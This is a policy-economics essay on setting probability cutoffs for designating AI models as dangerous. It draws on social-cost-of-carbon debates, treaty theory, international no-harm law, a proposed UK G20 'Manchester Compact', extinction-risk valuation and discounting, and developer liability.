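American governments have argued for years about whether to count harm abroad when they regulate carbon dioxide. The gas warms the whole planet wherever it comes from, so a country that cuts its emissions pays the full cost and gets only part of the benefit. The social cost of carbon is the dollar value of the harm done by emitting one more metric ton of carbon dioxide, counted either worldwide or in one country.

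Under Barack Obama, US agencies counted global harm when estimating the social cost of greenhouse gases. Donald Trump's first administration counted only harm within the United States, and Joe Biden's returned to counting global harm (Congressional Research Service, *Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases*, 2025). The Environmental Protection Agency then raised the global estimate, and EPA (2024) explains the new figure. *Economic Impacts of Climate Change in the United States* (Kopits, Kraynak and colleagues, 2025) collects newer estimates for the United States alone.

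| Estimate | Whose harm | Cost per ton | Discount rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First Trump administration, 2019 | United States | $1 to $8 | 7% to 3% |
| Biden administration, 2021 | World | $89 | 2.5% |
| EPA's later estimate | World | $230 | 2% |
| Three detailed models in Kopits and colleagues | United States | $21, $24 and $36 | 2% |
| Studies of temperature and national output in Kopits and colleagues | United States | $10 to $65 | 2% |
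| The more flexible of those studies, plus deaths from heat, cold and wildfire smoke | United States | $46 to $99 | 2% |

The figures are for emissions in 2030, except those from 2019. The discount rate is how much less a harm counts for each year it lies in the future. The very low figures from 2019 reflect both high discount rates and the decision to leave out other countries.

In the three detailed models, the harm to America at the same 2% rate is roughly 9% to 16% of EPA's $230, though the comparison is rough because the methods differ. The last row would give a larger share, but it includes deaths from wildfire smoke, which EPA's global figure leaves out. One older study implies a cost of about $1,000 per ton to America alone, because it assumes that warming slows economic growth permanently. So even a government that counts only the harm to its own citizens may not know how large that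 harm is.

The choice between domestic and global values can decide whether a rule goes ahead. A rule that costs $100 for each ton it prevents passes at the global value of $230 per ton but fails at the domestic value of $36.

EPA's main argument for the global figure was that harm abroad also hurts Americans. About 9 million Americans lived abroad in 2020, and American companies had $6.15 trillion of direct investment in other countries. Floods in Thailand in 2011 cost one American disk-drive maker $199 million and raised the price of electronics in American shops. Droughts and storms can also cause wars or mass migration that affect American security. The models used for the domestic estimates leave out many of these effects.

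Supporters of a global value also argue that using one encourages other countries to do so too, which benefits Americans. Opponents, as the Congressional Research Service notes, doubt that other countries would fully reciprocate and think that American rules should be judged by their effects on Americans. Trump's 2025 executive order on energy argues that if strict rules make American energy uncompetitive, less efficient foreign producers take a larger share of the market and pollution rises. EPA quoted this argument when it announced a review of the social cost of carbon. The problem is the same when attackers switch to a foreign AI model. It is a good reason to count only the pollution that a rule prevents after allowing for this shift, but not to ignore the harm that pollution does abroad.

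A domestic analysis can also count costs and harms inconsistently. EPA points out that American analyses usually include the full cost to companies operating in the country, even when foreign owners or customers pay part of it. A government that did this for AI would count all of L but only its own part of H. If the country bore 4% of the harm, its cutoff would be 11.1%, the same as the developer's.

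The second Trump administration has gone further and stopped putting a price on climate damage in some major decisions. Chemnick (2025) reports in *EPA leaves social cost of carbon on the cutting-room floor* that EPA's proposal to repeal limits on power plants gave no value for the extra damage. According to Resources' *Losing the Endangerment Finding*, the agency also left climate damage out of its 2026 analysis of vehicle standards, arguing that the uncertainty in the estimates would be larger than the repeal's effect on global temperature. Leaving out an uncertain harm gives it a value of zero, which is below every estimate in the table. A federal appeals court rejected this approach in 2008, writing that the value of cutting emissions was "certainly not zero".

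### When a treaty can enforce itself

If several countries lowered their cutoffs together, each would gain from the others' caution. But that gain is a public good, meaning that nobody can be excluded from it. A country can therefore free ride, benefiting from other countries' caution without lowering its own cutoff.

*A Theory of International Cooperation* (Barrett, 1998) models the problem with N identical countries. In the simplest version, a country that cooperates loses c, and every country, including that one, gains d. Because c is larger than d but smaller than N × d, no country gains by cooperating alone, but all of them gain if they all cooperate.

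A treaty lets its members choose together, but countries are free to stay out or leave. If the treaty has k members, they gain by cooperating only if k × d is larger than c. Barrett finds that the number of countries that join is the smallest for which this is true. The treaty is self-enforcing because if one member left, the others would no longer gain by cooperating and would stop, which would leave that country worse off. But once the treaty has enough members to work, another country would lose c by joining and gain only d, so it stays out.

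For example, suppose each of ten countries could adopt a lower cutoff at a cost of $2.5 billion, and each time one did so, every country would gain $1 billion. If all ten took part, their total gain after costs would be $75 billion. But three countries are enough to make a treaty worthwhile, since each of them gets $3 billion for $2.5 billion. The other seven get $3 billion each without paying. The total gain after costs is therefore only $22.5 billion.

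If the cost were $9.5 billion instead, a group of nine would lose by cooperating, so all ten would have to join. The treaty would be self-enforcing with full membership, but the total gain would be only $5 billion. This illustrates Barrett's main result that a worldwide treaty of this kind can be self-enforcing only when there is little to gain from it.

Smaller groups have better prospects for cooperation. In Barrett's model, two countries can always sustain full cooperation, because the treaty collapses if either leaves. FAO's *International environmental agreements reconsidered* gives the example of the North Pacific Fur Seal Treaty, which succeeded with only four members. If most of the danger comes from models built in the United States and China, an agreement between those two countries could achieve a lot without the other 190 or so. Real rivals are less alike than the countries in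 Barrett's model, though, and each would need a way to check what the other's developers were doing.

Treaties can also punish free riders in ways that hurt their own members less. The Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, restricted trade between members and non-members. Barrett credits this threat with deterring free riding, although the protocol also had an easier task, because the benefits were so large that every industrial country would have wanted to ban the chemicals even on its own. *Earth stewardship* describes Nordhaus's similar idea of a climate club, whose members would give each other trade benefits that outsiders couldn't get. An AI treaty could offer its members access to advanced chips or restricted models. But *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2019) finds that linking trade to a public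 good at best turns the problem into one of coordination, where countries would join if they expected enough others to join, and might stay out otherwise.

Fear of a catastrophe can help too, but only if countries know what would trigger it. *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes* (Barrett, 2012) discusses an experiment in which six players each received €40. If the group put at least €120 into a common fund over ten rounds, each player kept whatever they had left. Otherwise, each had a 90% chance of losing it. Only half of the ten groups reached the target, probably because the players couldn't talk to each other.

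Barrett shows that a treaty would have solved the players' problem. If each player agreed to pay €20, each would keep €20. If one player withdrew, the other five could cut their total contribution to €84. The player who withdrew would then be left to pay the last €36 and would keep only €4, so nobody would want to withdraw.

This works because everyone knows that €120 is enough. Barrett finds that uncertainty about how bad a catastrophe would be doesn't change the result, but uncertainty about the tipping point normally makes coordination collapse. If nobody knows how much is enough, each country can cut its contribution a little and only slightly raise the risk. AI looks more like this second case, because governments can agree on a capability threshold, but nobody knows exactly which level of ability would lead to a disaster.

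### The no-harm rule

International law already bars countries from letting serious pollution cross their borders. In the 1920s and 1930s, sulphur fumes from a smelter in Trail, British Columbia, damaged crops and forests in Washington State. The two governments agreed to arbitration, and in 1941 the tribunal ruled that no state may use its territory, or let others use it, in a way that causes injury by fumes in another state. Canada had to pay for damage done by a private company, and the smelter had to control its emissions.

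The ruling applied only where the harm was serious and the evidence was "clear and convincing". That is a much higher standard than a 0.5% cutoff. Later international law puts more weight on prevention. In 2001, the United Nations' International Law Commission adopted articles on transboundary harm that cover a low probability of disastrous harm as well as a high probability of lesser harm. The articles aren't a binding treaty, and it's unclear how far they cover software because they apply to harm caused by an activity's "physical consequences".

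Private misuse also makes it harder to hold a country responsible than it was at Trail, where everyone knew which chimney the smoke came from. If a criminal used an American model to attack a hospital in Brazil, the American government wouldn't usually be responsible for the criminal's actions. Brazil would have to show that the United States had failed to take reasonable care, and there is no settled view of what reasonable care means for a model with a 2% chance of having a dangerous capability. Brazil would probably also need American consent to take the case to an international court.

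Even a modest chance of having to pay would lower a country's cutoff, though. If the country with 4% of the harm expected to compensate foreigners for 20% of their harm, its share would rise to 23% and its cutoff would fall from 7.0% to 1.3%. If it expected to compensate them for only 1%, its cutoff would be 5.7%. Under present law, compensation of 1% is probably closer to the truth than 20%.

### The Manchester Compact

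Britain is seeking an agreement on AI safety through the G20, a group of large economies that it will lead in 2027. Andy Burnham, the prime minister, argued in September 2026 that governments rather than technology companies should take the biggest decisions about AI (Koopman, 2026, *UK to champion global AI rulebook during G20 presidency*). On 30 November he proposed a "Manchester Compact", named after the city due to host the leaders' summit on 27 and 28 November 2027 (Cabinet Office, 2026).

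In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the Prime Minister's Office lists four guardrails for the compact. AI should do what people want, and people should be able to step in when it goes wrong. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. AI should serve purposes such as science and medicine, and bad actors should be kept from using it.

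Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, is due to publish details of new international standards before the G20 meets in Miami. Burnham has also offered the institute's expertise to other countries. That could help countries without frontier developers, which have a lot to lose if a dangerous capability is missed but often can't run the tests themselves.

Britain's position fits the theory. It would bear part of the harm from a missed capability wherever the developer was based, while much of the lost profit from over-designation would fall on American companies. Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee that organisations reported more AI-assisted cyberattacks in November than in the previous six months combined (transcript in Byrne, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, 2026). Britain has also chosen to seek international agreement before passing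 its own AI law (Business Quarter, *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation*, 2026), which makes sense if one strict country can achieve little.

None of the four guardrails specifies how probable a dangerous capability must be before a developer acts, so a country could agree to all four and still let its developers keep a cutoff of 11%. But incident reports and independent checks would make a high cutoff easier to notice, and governments could then negotiate about it.

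*«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (Enikos, 2026), a Greek summary of Politico's reporting, lists American reservations, China's ambitions, pressure from technology companies and a tight schedule among the obstacles to agreement. In Barrett's model, vague principles could attract many members because joining would require little of them, while a strict common cutoff would give countries more reason to stay out.

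Plans for incidents that cross borders are less developed. Burnham calls for quick reporting but doesn't say which foreign governments a developer or regulator would have to warn. Microsoft has a more detailed proposal, in which governments would describe incidents in compatible terms, name national points of contact, set up secure channels for warnings and practise their response together. These measures should attract fewer free riders than a common cutoff, because a country without a contact point may miss a warning about an attack on its own hospitals. But they mostly reduce the damage after a capability has been missed, so they do little to change a country's cutoff.

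### When governments count foreign harm

Governments give some weight to harm in allied countries, partly because they need their allies. *Burnham and Trump strike UK-US defence AI deal* (Koopman, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Burnham was preparing to announce a defence AI deal with the United States. An American government that let a model do serious damage in Britain would be hurting a military partner.

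Even a little concern for other countries lowers a government's cutoff considerably, as concern for others did for the developer. If the government that bears 4% of the harm gives foreign losses a tenth of the weight of its own, its effective share of the harm rises to 13.6%, while its share of the loss from over-designation rises only to 64%, so its cutoff falls from 7.0% to 2.3%. This concern may not extend to rivals, however. A government that sees harm to an adversary as an advantage could have a higher cutoff than one that ignores that harm.

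Fear of retaliation can give a country a reason to consider harm abroad when it sets its cutoff, even harm to a rival. If a missed capability badly damaged another country, that country might impose tariffs, ban the developer's products or withhold supplies, but only if it knew where the model came from.

The carbon figures also show that a government can choose to count foreign harm in full. American agencies did so under Obama and Biden, and a federal appeals court upheld the practice in 2016. White House guidance from 2023 allowed it when, for example, counting harm abroad might persuade other countries to act. But both Trump administrations reversed the policy by executive order, so other countries could not rely on it for long.

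## How much do future generations and extinction lower the cutoff?

A government that fully counted foreigners' losses would still leave out people who haven't been born yet. Most missed capabilities would do these people little harm, because countries recover from cyberattacks and even pandemics. But human extinction would be permanent, and a small chance of it can raise H far above the $200 billion in the running example.

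### Adding the future to H

Suppose a missed capability carries a 0.1% chance of ending humanity, and designation would remove that chance. Extinction would end the world's output, which is very roughly $100 trillion a year. If output stays constant, the discounted value of all future output is one year's output divided by the discount rate.

At a 3% discount rate, all future output is worth about $3,300 trillion. A 0.1% chance of losing it adds $3.3 trillion to H, which raises H to about $3.5 trillion and lowers the cutoff from 0.5% to 0.03%. At a 1% discount rate, H is about $10.2 trillion and the cutoff is 0.01%.

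At a 3% discount rate, about 77% of the loss falls within the first 50 years, when many people alive today would still be living. The share drops to 39% at a 1% rate, so distant generations get most of the weight only when the discount rate is low.

The 0.1% chance of extinction is invented, and it matters at least as much as the discount rate. If the chance were 1 in 100,000, extinction would add only $33 billion to H at a 3% rate, and the cutoff would barely move, from 0.50% to 0.43%. The Australian Treasury's *The economics of human extinction* (2026), a lecture by the economist and politician Andrew Leigh, cites a survey of 2,778 AI researchers whose median estimate of the chance of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording. But that estimate is for AI as a whole, so a committee can't tell from it how much of the risk would come from releasing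 one model without a designation.

### Two reasons to discount

The Ramsey formula, named after the economist Frank Ramsey, divides the discount rate into two parts:

r = δ + ηg

Here g is the yearly growth in consumption per person, and η is how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. If η is 1, a dollar is worth half as much to someone who consumes twice as much. The rate of pure time preference, δ, is how much less a benefit counts for each year of delay, just because it comes later. With η at 1, growth of 2% and pure time preference of 1%, the discount rate is 3%.

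Discounting for growth is fairly uncontroversial for money. If our grandchildren will be much richer than we are, taking $100 from them does less harm than taking $100 from us. But richer people also have more to lose. If output grew at 2% a year, a 3% discount rate would value the future at $10,000 trillion, the same as a 1% rate with flat output. When η is 1 and population is constant, the two effects of growth cancel, and only pure time preference reduces the value of the future.

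The growth part of the discount rate also fits deaths badly, because a death is no less bad when the person is rich. *Does a discount rate measure the costs of climate change* describes the usual practice of converting every effect into discounted consumption, which simplifies the calculation but hides this difference between deaths and lost consumption.

In *Against the social discount rate*, Cowen and Parfit (1992) reject pure time preference. They see no more reason to discount an injury for happening in a hundred years than for happening a thousand miles away. Some later harms are less likely to happen, and some will fall on richer people, but an analyst can account for each of those factors directly. They don't justify discounting every later harm at the same rate.

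The disagreement is hard to avoid because discounting compounds. At 5% a year, as Leigh points out, one life today counts for more than 8 billion lives in 500 years. Even at 1%, it counts for about 145. People don't always accept this weighting. The economist Kenneth Arrow notes that rules on nuclear waste, which require a very low chance of a leak for ten thousand years, imply almost no discounting.

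One argument for pure time preference is that, without it, morality would demand too much of people alive now. A sacrifice of $1,000 that gave every later generation $10 would be worthwhile if there were enough later generations, and so would almost any larger sacrifice with a permanent return. Mogensen suggests a different defence in *The only ethical argument for positive delta*. Most moral philosophers think δ, the rate of pure time preference, should be zero, but they may have overlooked reasons that depend on who is acting. Parents may favour their own children over strangers, and a generation might similarly favour itself and the generations soon after it.

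Mogensen discusses the philosopher Derek Parfit's objection that this kind of favouritism gives no reason to discount grave harms. I may spend my money on my own child's education instead of a stranger's, but I may not poison a stranger to save my child some trouble. Missing a dangerous capability is more like poisoning the stranger, because the present generation would be imposing a danger on later ones. A low δ is therefore easier to defend for designation than for decisions about how much to save.

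### What output leaves out

Output counts only goods and services, so it misses most of the value that extinction would destroy. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, puts the value of a year of life in the United States at about $250,000, or six times what an average person consumes in a year.

Counting deaths among people already alive gives a much larger figure. A 0.1% chance of extinction is 8 million expected deaths. If each death counts for $14.2 million, the American value of a statistical life, H rises to about $114 trillion and the cutoff falls below 0.001%. If the value varies with income, the average is about $2.2 million and the deaths add about $18 trillion, still more than five times the $3.3 trillion that the risk to future output adds at a 3% rate. The usual objection that this method suits only small risks is weaker here, because each person's risk is at most 0.1%.

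Adding these amounts to the lost output would double-count some of the loss, because people value staying alive partly for the consumption it allows. Neither measure includes animals or the people who would otherwise have been born. Counting animals could raise or lower the estimated loss. Leigh cites an argument that most wild animals may suffer more than they flourish, and that future humans might be able to help them.

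### Why future people widen the private gap

Leigh points out that future people can't vote, bargain, buy insurance or sue. They also can't stop buying a developer's products. A developer that considers only its own costs therefore has almost no reason to care about them, and extinction would leave nobody to claim damages.

In the running example, the developer bears $4 billion of the harm from a missed capability. If the developer is worth $1 trillion, a 0.1% chance of extinction adds $1 billion to its expected loss, and the possible deaths of its 5,000 employees add about $0.07 billion. The developer's cutoff falls only from 11.1% to about 9%, while society's falls by a factor of at least 18.

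| What H includes | H | α | Society's cutoff | Developer's cutoff | Ratio of their odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extinction | $200 billion | 2% | 0.5% | 11.1% | 25 |
| Future output at 3% | $3.5 trillion | 0.14% | 0.03% | 9% | about 350 |
| Future output at 1% | $10.2 trillion | 0.05% | 0.01% | 9% | about 1,000 |

The developer's dollar loss hardly changes between the rows, so its share of the harm, α, shrinks as H grows.

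The people who set the cutoff could close much of this gap by caring about losses to others. If they gave everyone else's losses, including those of future people, a tenth of the weight they give the company's own, the cutoff would fall from 9% to about 0.15% at the 3% discount rate. Their concern for others matters more here than anything courts or customers can do to the company.

### Is losing the whole future worse than losing everyone alive?

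In 1984, Parfit asked readers to compare three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 99% of people, and one that kills everyone (summarised in Alexandrie and Eden, *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost Effective*). If only people alive now matter, nearly all of the harm of extinction comes from the first 99% of deaths. Parfit thought the last 1% made the larger difference, because survivors could rebuild and have descendants for a very long time.

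How much the risk of extinction lowers the cutoff depends on how to value the lives of people who would never be born, which is disputed. On the total view, a world with more good lives is better, so extinction destroys the value of every life that would have followed. On a person-affecting view, an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for someone. People who are never born don't lose anything, so extinction is only about as bad as the deaths of everyone alive.

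The philosopher Nick Bostrom took the total view much further in 2013. He calculated that if the future could hold at least 10^16 lives, cutting the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth at least 100 million lives. On those numbers, the 0.1% in the running example is worth 10 trillion lives, over a thousand times the present population.

In *Catastrophe* (2004), the American judge Richard Posner tried to put a dollar value on extinction using ordinary economic tools. An article reposted on Afflictor reports that he multiplied the value of a life by an estimate of the Earth's future population and got an illustrative figure of $336,000 trillion. Bostrom objected that this leaves out later generations. Even without them, Posner's figure would make H $336 trillion in the running example and the cutoff about 0.0003%.

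A dollar value for extinction isn't enough to decide what to do if nobody knows the probability. One of Posner's cases was a physics experiment that might, in theory, turn the Earth into a small ball of exotic matter. Parson (2007), in *The Big One*, reports that one laboratory put the upper limit on this risk at 1 in 500,000 a year and another at 1 in 500 million, while more favourable assumptions gave 1 in 500 billion. Using Posner's dollar value for extinction, the expected loss is $672 billion a year at the first figure and less than $1 million at the last. Parson agrees with Posner that such risks deserve more attention, but finds that Posner develops the cost-benefit framework thinly and applies it unevenly.

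### Are present lives enough?

A committee may not need to settle how much future generations matter. Shulman and Thornley argue in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that the US government should spend far more on preventing catastrophes even if future generations don't matter at all. They consider spending $400 billion over ten years on measures against pandemics, nuclear war and AI disasters, and assume this would cut the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least 5 billion people by 0.1 percentage points.

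Such a catastrophe would kill at least five-ninths of the world's population. If Americans died at the same rate, the package would save about 181,500 of them on average. Shulman and Thornley value each life at only $7 million, which gives $1.27 trillion. They then discount this at 7% a year for ten years, leaving $646 billion. About 80% of the benefit, or $517 billion, goes to Americans who are already alive, which is more than the package costs.

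With assumptions they find more reasonable, the benefits are more than 20 times the costs. The weak point is the 0.1-percentage-point reduction, which they defend as a low bar but don't derive from evidence about each measure. Under their cautious assumptions, the package's costs would exceed its benefits to living Americans alone if the reduction were below about 0.08 percentage points.

The same reasoning greatly lowers the cutoff for designation. In the running example, a 0.1% chance of extinction means 340,000 expected American deaths, valued at $4.8 trillion. A government that counted only living Americans, and bore 60% of the loss from over-designation, would have a cutoff of about 0.012%. Without the extinction risk, a government that bore 4% of the harm had a cutoff of 7.0%. Because extinction would kill its own citizens too, even a selfish government that ignores foreigners and future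 generations has a strong reason to be careful.

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) reaches a similar conclusion from a formal model. The model assumes a 1% chance of extinction over the next ten years and that spending could eliminate at most half of this risk. Spending a whole year's output would achieve half of that possible reduction. If people care only about their own lives, valued at $10 million each, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of output every year for the decade. If they also value one future generation as large as the present one, the best policy is to spend 29.5%.

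Jones then tried 10 million combinations of assumptions. In the selfish version, optimal spending averaged 8.1% of output, but it was zero in a third of cases because the risk was tiny or the spending did little to reduce it. Lowering the assumed initial risk to 0.1% is enough to make optimal spending zero if the other assumptions stay the same.

A 0.1% risk could still justify designation. In Jones's model, the first dollar spent on a risk of that size would avert only about 30 cents of harm, but designation could avert much more per dollar. If an AI model has a 5% chance of having the capability, and H is $3.5 trillion, designating it averts about $177 billion of expected harm and costs about $1 billion.

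### What future people could gain from AI

Future people also stand to gain from AI, and Jones asked in an earlier paper how much extinction risk those gains could justify. In the simplest version of the model, AI raises consumption by 10% a year, but each year of use carries a 1% chance of killing everyone. Using AI for longer is worthwhile until a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption, because the expected loss from a 1% risk of death then equals the gain from 10% growth. In the United States, a year of life is now worth about six times a year's consumption.

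How long people should use AI depends heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. With a 1% yearly risk of extinction, they should use it for 40 years if extra consumption loses value slowly (η is 1). Consumption would rise about 55-fold, and the chance of extinction would be one in three. If extra consumption loses value faster (η is 2), they should stop after four and a half years, with consumption 57% higher and a 4% chance of extinction. If the yearly risk is 2%, they shouldn't start in either case.

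In a second version, people face the whole risk at once when they adopt AI. The table gives the highest chance of extinction worth accepting when η is 2:

| What AI delivers | Lifespans stay at 100 years | Lifespans double to 200 years |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of 10% a year | 4.9% | 29.0% |
| Unlimited consumption at once | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| Unlimited consumption, with less discounting | 3.1% | 91.2% |

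Even unlimited consumption justifies little risk of extinction, because extra wealth can add only so much to a life. Longer lives justify much more risk. If AI brings only wealth, people who discount the future less are more cautious, because they give more weight to the future that extinction would destroy. If AI also doubles lifespans, discounting the future less makes people far more willing to accept the risk, because everyone in that future would benefit.

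These numbers don't apply directly to designation, because Jones compares using AI with never using it, whereas a designated model usually arrives later or with restrictions. Jones acknowledges that waiting may be best while safety work lowers the risk. *‘The AI Dilemma’*, an online extension of the paper, adds economic growth from other sources and pauses for safety work, and finds that growth without AI weakens the case for accepting high risks. If adding safeguards to a dangerous model would take three months, a developer couldn't use the 29% in the table to justify releasing it without them.

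Jones also treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as equal to the certain death of 10% of people. Parfit would disagree, and on his view the acceptable risks would be lower.

### Does a dangerous future lower the value of averting one danger?

People who worry most about extinction often think that humanity faces many threats at once. Thorstad argues in *High risk, low reward* that this belief makes averting any one threat less valuable, because people who survive it may soon die from another.

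In Thorstad's simplest model, each century of human life is worth v and carries the same chance of extinction, r. The expected value of the future is then

v(1 − r)/r

The future is worth four centuries like this one if the risk of extinction is 20% per century, and nearly a thousand if it is 0.1%. Cutting this century's risk by f (0.01 for one percentage point) is worth f × v/r, where v is the value of a century like this one and r is the background risk per century. Each percentage point is therefore worth less when the background risk is higher.

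If v is a century of output, or $10,000 trillion, removing a 0.1% chance of extinction is worth $50 trillion when the background risk is 20% and $10,000 trillion when it is 0.1%. These figures don't discount for time. Background risk acts as the discount instead, since people can't enjoy a future they don't live to see. Even a background risk of 20% puts society's cutoff at about 0.002%, below every cutoff for future output in the earlier table. Thorstad's argument weakens claims that the future has astronomical value, but not the case for a low cutoff.

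The best reply is that we may be living in a short "time of perils", after which the risk falls. Suppose the risk is 20% per century for this century and the next, then 0.1% per century forever. Removing the one-off 0.1% chance of extinction is then worth about $8,000 trillion. If the dangerous period lasts 20 centuries, it is worth only about $190 trillion. Thorstad compares this with someone who has a 20% chance of dying each day. They should put a lot of effort into surviving if the danger lasts a weekend, but if it lasts a year, they will almost certainly die anyway and might do better to enjoy the time they have.

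Thorstad doubts that the risk will fall far enough and soon enough. The hope that humanity will grow wiser is vague, and colonies on other planets would protect more against asteroids than against engineered diseases or hostile AI. Humanity can also survive for very long only if the risk is extremely low. *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* gives the example of a 0.001% risk every thousand years, which would leave humanity only a 0.0045% chance of lasting a billion years.

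But an uncertain committee has to average over the possibilities. If it gave a 1% chance to a future with a constant risk of 0.1% per century, that possibility would add $100 trillion to H, twice the total in the pessimistic case. Thorstad's argument is therefore strongest against someone who is confident that the danger will last.

### When the stakes swamp the evidence

As H grows, the cutoff approaches zero and test results eventually stop affecting the decision. In the test-score example, the best cutoff leads to designating 57% of harmless models when H is $200 billion, 95% when it is $3.5 trillion, and 98% when it is $10.2 trillion. At $10,000 trillion, only about one harmless model in 90 million would score low enough to avoid designation.

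Philosophers call this problem fanaticism, which means letting a tiny probability of an enormous gain or loss outweigh every other consideration. It also arises outside AI. RealClearScience's *How Much Should We Spend to Avert Our Own Extinction?* (2020) reports an estimate that extinction would cost $150 quintillion if every present and future life is valued at $50,000. It would then make sense to spend up to $750 trillion a year on stopping asteroids, more than nine times the world's annual output at the time.

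One response is to ignore probabilities below some level. Suppose a model has a 0.5% chance of having the capability, and the capability has a 0.1% chance of causing extinction, for a combined chance of 1 in 200,000. A committee that ignored anything below 1 in 100,000 could leave extinction out of its calculation. But it could do the same for each of the next thousand such models, which together would carry about a 0.5% chance of extinction. The result therefore depends on whether the committee assesses models one at a time or together.

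A second response is to cap how bad any outcome can be. This keeps H finite, including when heavy tails could otherwise make it infinite. But the cutoff then depends on the cap someone chooses. If the cap is $1,000 trillion, a 0.1% chance of extinction can add at most $1 trillion to H.

Shulman and Thornley argue on political grounds that giving overwhelming weight to future generations "overshoots". It would justify cutting pensions and medical care to pay for things like sealed underground colonies, and voters would reject this, so a democratic government couldn't keep it up. They recommend paying for whatever passes an ordinary cost-benefit test, plus refuges and similar projects if people now alive want to fund them for the sake of the future. They expect this to reduce extinction risk by almost as much as giving future generations overwhelming weight would.

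This is sensible advice for a government, although it doesn't show that future people matter less. Voters may also be willing to pay more than their own safety warrants, since many would hate to be the generation that ended everything earlier generations built. In the running example, an ordinary test that counted only living Americans already gave a cutoff of 0.012%, so leaving out the distant future makes the problem smaller but doesn't remove it.

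The most important correction is to L, which has stayed at $1 billion while H has included lives and future centuries. A needless designation can delay benefits to future people too. About 60 million people die each year. If AI will eventually halve that number, delaying all of its medical benefits by one day would lead to about 82,000 more deaths. Weighing those deaths against the 8 million expected from a 0.1% chance of extinction gives a cutoff of 1%. A one-hour delay gives about 0.04%.

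Holding back one company's model for a day would probably delay medicine by much less than a day, because rivals and older models would still be available. Nobody knows how much less, but the length of the delay affects the cutoff more than most disputes about discounting do. Alexandrie and Eden note that, in standard models, saving lives today or changing birth rates can also affect how many people live in the future, so extinction isn't the only event with lasting effects.

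Bostrom answers the argument from delay by arguing that if humanity could last a billion years, cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of ten million years, because a delay uses up only a little of the future while extinction removes all of it. For the same reason, a one-day delay matters much less if the future is long. Suppose the world loses one day's worth of everything people value through over-designation. If humanity can expect another 500 years, which is roughly what a 20% risk of extinction per century implies, the cutoff is about 0.5%. If it can expect a billion years, the cutoff falls to about 3 in a billion.

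The cutoff stops falling only if over-designation can itself make extinction more likely. It might do so by slowing work on vaccines or by letting a more reckless developer take the lead. Write q for the chance of extinction that designating a dangerous model removes, and u for the chance that designating a harmless one adds. As the value of the future grows, everything else becomes negligible and the cutoff approaches

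u / (u + q)

The size of the future cancels out because it multiplies both risks. If q is 1 in 1,000 and u is 1 in 10 million, the cutoff can't fall below about 0.01%, however many people might live in the future. If u is instead 1 in 100,000, the cutoff can't fall below about 1%, and test results can again affect the decision. Needless designations could also make extinction less likely, for example by slowing a dangerous race between developers. Then u would be negative, and society should designate every model. Nobody has a good estimate of u, and it isn't clear whether it is positive.

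## Can liability or taxes move the developer's cutoff?

A government can change a developer's cutoff without setting it directly. If liability or a tax makes the developer pay for the harm from a missed capability, the developer's share of that harm (α) rises and its cutoff falls.

Negligence law makes a company pay only if it failed to take reasonable care. A court would have to decide, for example, whether it was reasonable to release a model with an 8% chance of having a dangerous capability. Strict liability makes the company pay for the harm it causes however careful it was, so the court can skip that question. If s is the chance that victims sue successfully, and A is the most the developer can pay, it expects a missed capability to cost it

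s × (the smaller of H and A)

Dividing this by H gives α, leaving aside other costs such as lost customers.

### How much should the developer pay?

If every suit succeeds and the developer can pay the full $200 billion, α is 1. With β at 0.5, the developer's cutoff is 0.5/200.5, or 0.25%, which is half of society's. The developer designates too readily because it counts all of the harm but ignores the half of the over-designation loss that falls on users. In the test-score example, this mistake adds about $0.03 billion to society's expected loss per model, compared with $2.2 billion when the developer bears only 2% of the harm.

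If the developer pays for half of the harm, α equals β and its cutoff equals society's. The ideal payment is therefore βH, or $100 billion here. Courts that try to compensate victims in full would aim for $200 billion.

| Case | H | Developer expects to pay | α | Developer's cutoff | Society's cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running example | $200 billion | $4 billion | 0.02 | 11.1% | 0.5% |
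| One suit in ten succeeds | $200 billion | $20 billion | 0.1 | 2.4% | 0.5% |
| Half payment | $200 billion | $100 billion | 0.5 | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Full payment | $200 billion | $200 billion | 1 | 0.25% | 0.5% |
| Assets run out | $2 trillion | $100 billion | 0.05 | 0.5% | 0.05% |

In the last row, the developer has only $100 billion, so its cutoff odds are ten times society's.

The formula also overstates the effect of liability when H averages very different outcomes. If the $200 billion represents a 1-in-10 chance of a $2 trillion disaster, a developer with $100 billion expects to pay only $10 billion, so α is 0.05 and the cutoff is 4.8%. The calculation has to cap the developer's payment in each outcome before averaging.

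### What the law makes developers pay now

Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, say the United States relies mostly on existing tort law, consumer protection and enforcement after harm occurs. Under that approach, s is probably well below 1 for misuse, because the victim of an AI-assisted attack has to find out which model the attacker used, and the developer can argue that the attacker, not the model, caused the harm. California's suit against OpenAI may show how far existing law applies to AI developers. In September 2025, two US senators introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would let people sue AI developers under federal product liability law.

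The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, and it counts software, including AI, as a product. People can claim for death, injury, damaged property and lost data without proving carelessness, but they must show that the product was defective. Only individuals can claim, so a hospital couldn't recover its own losses from a cyberattack under the directive. It is unclear whether a model is defective just because a criminal can misuse it. The European Commission dropped a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025.

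### When the harm exceeds the developer's assets

A company is judgment-proof when it can't pay for all the harm it may cause. Once a disaster is big enough to bankrupt the company, a bigger one would cost shareholders no more, so they have too little reason to prevent the worst outcomes.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout 2025) reports strong evidence of this effect from environmental liability. One study it cites, by the economist Judson Boomhower, found that small oil and gas drillers in Texas substantially improved their environmental records after an insurance requirement made it harder for companies to escape liability through bankruptcy.

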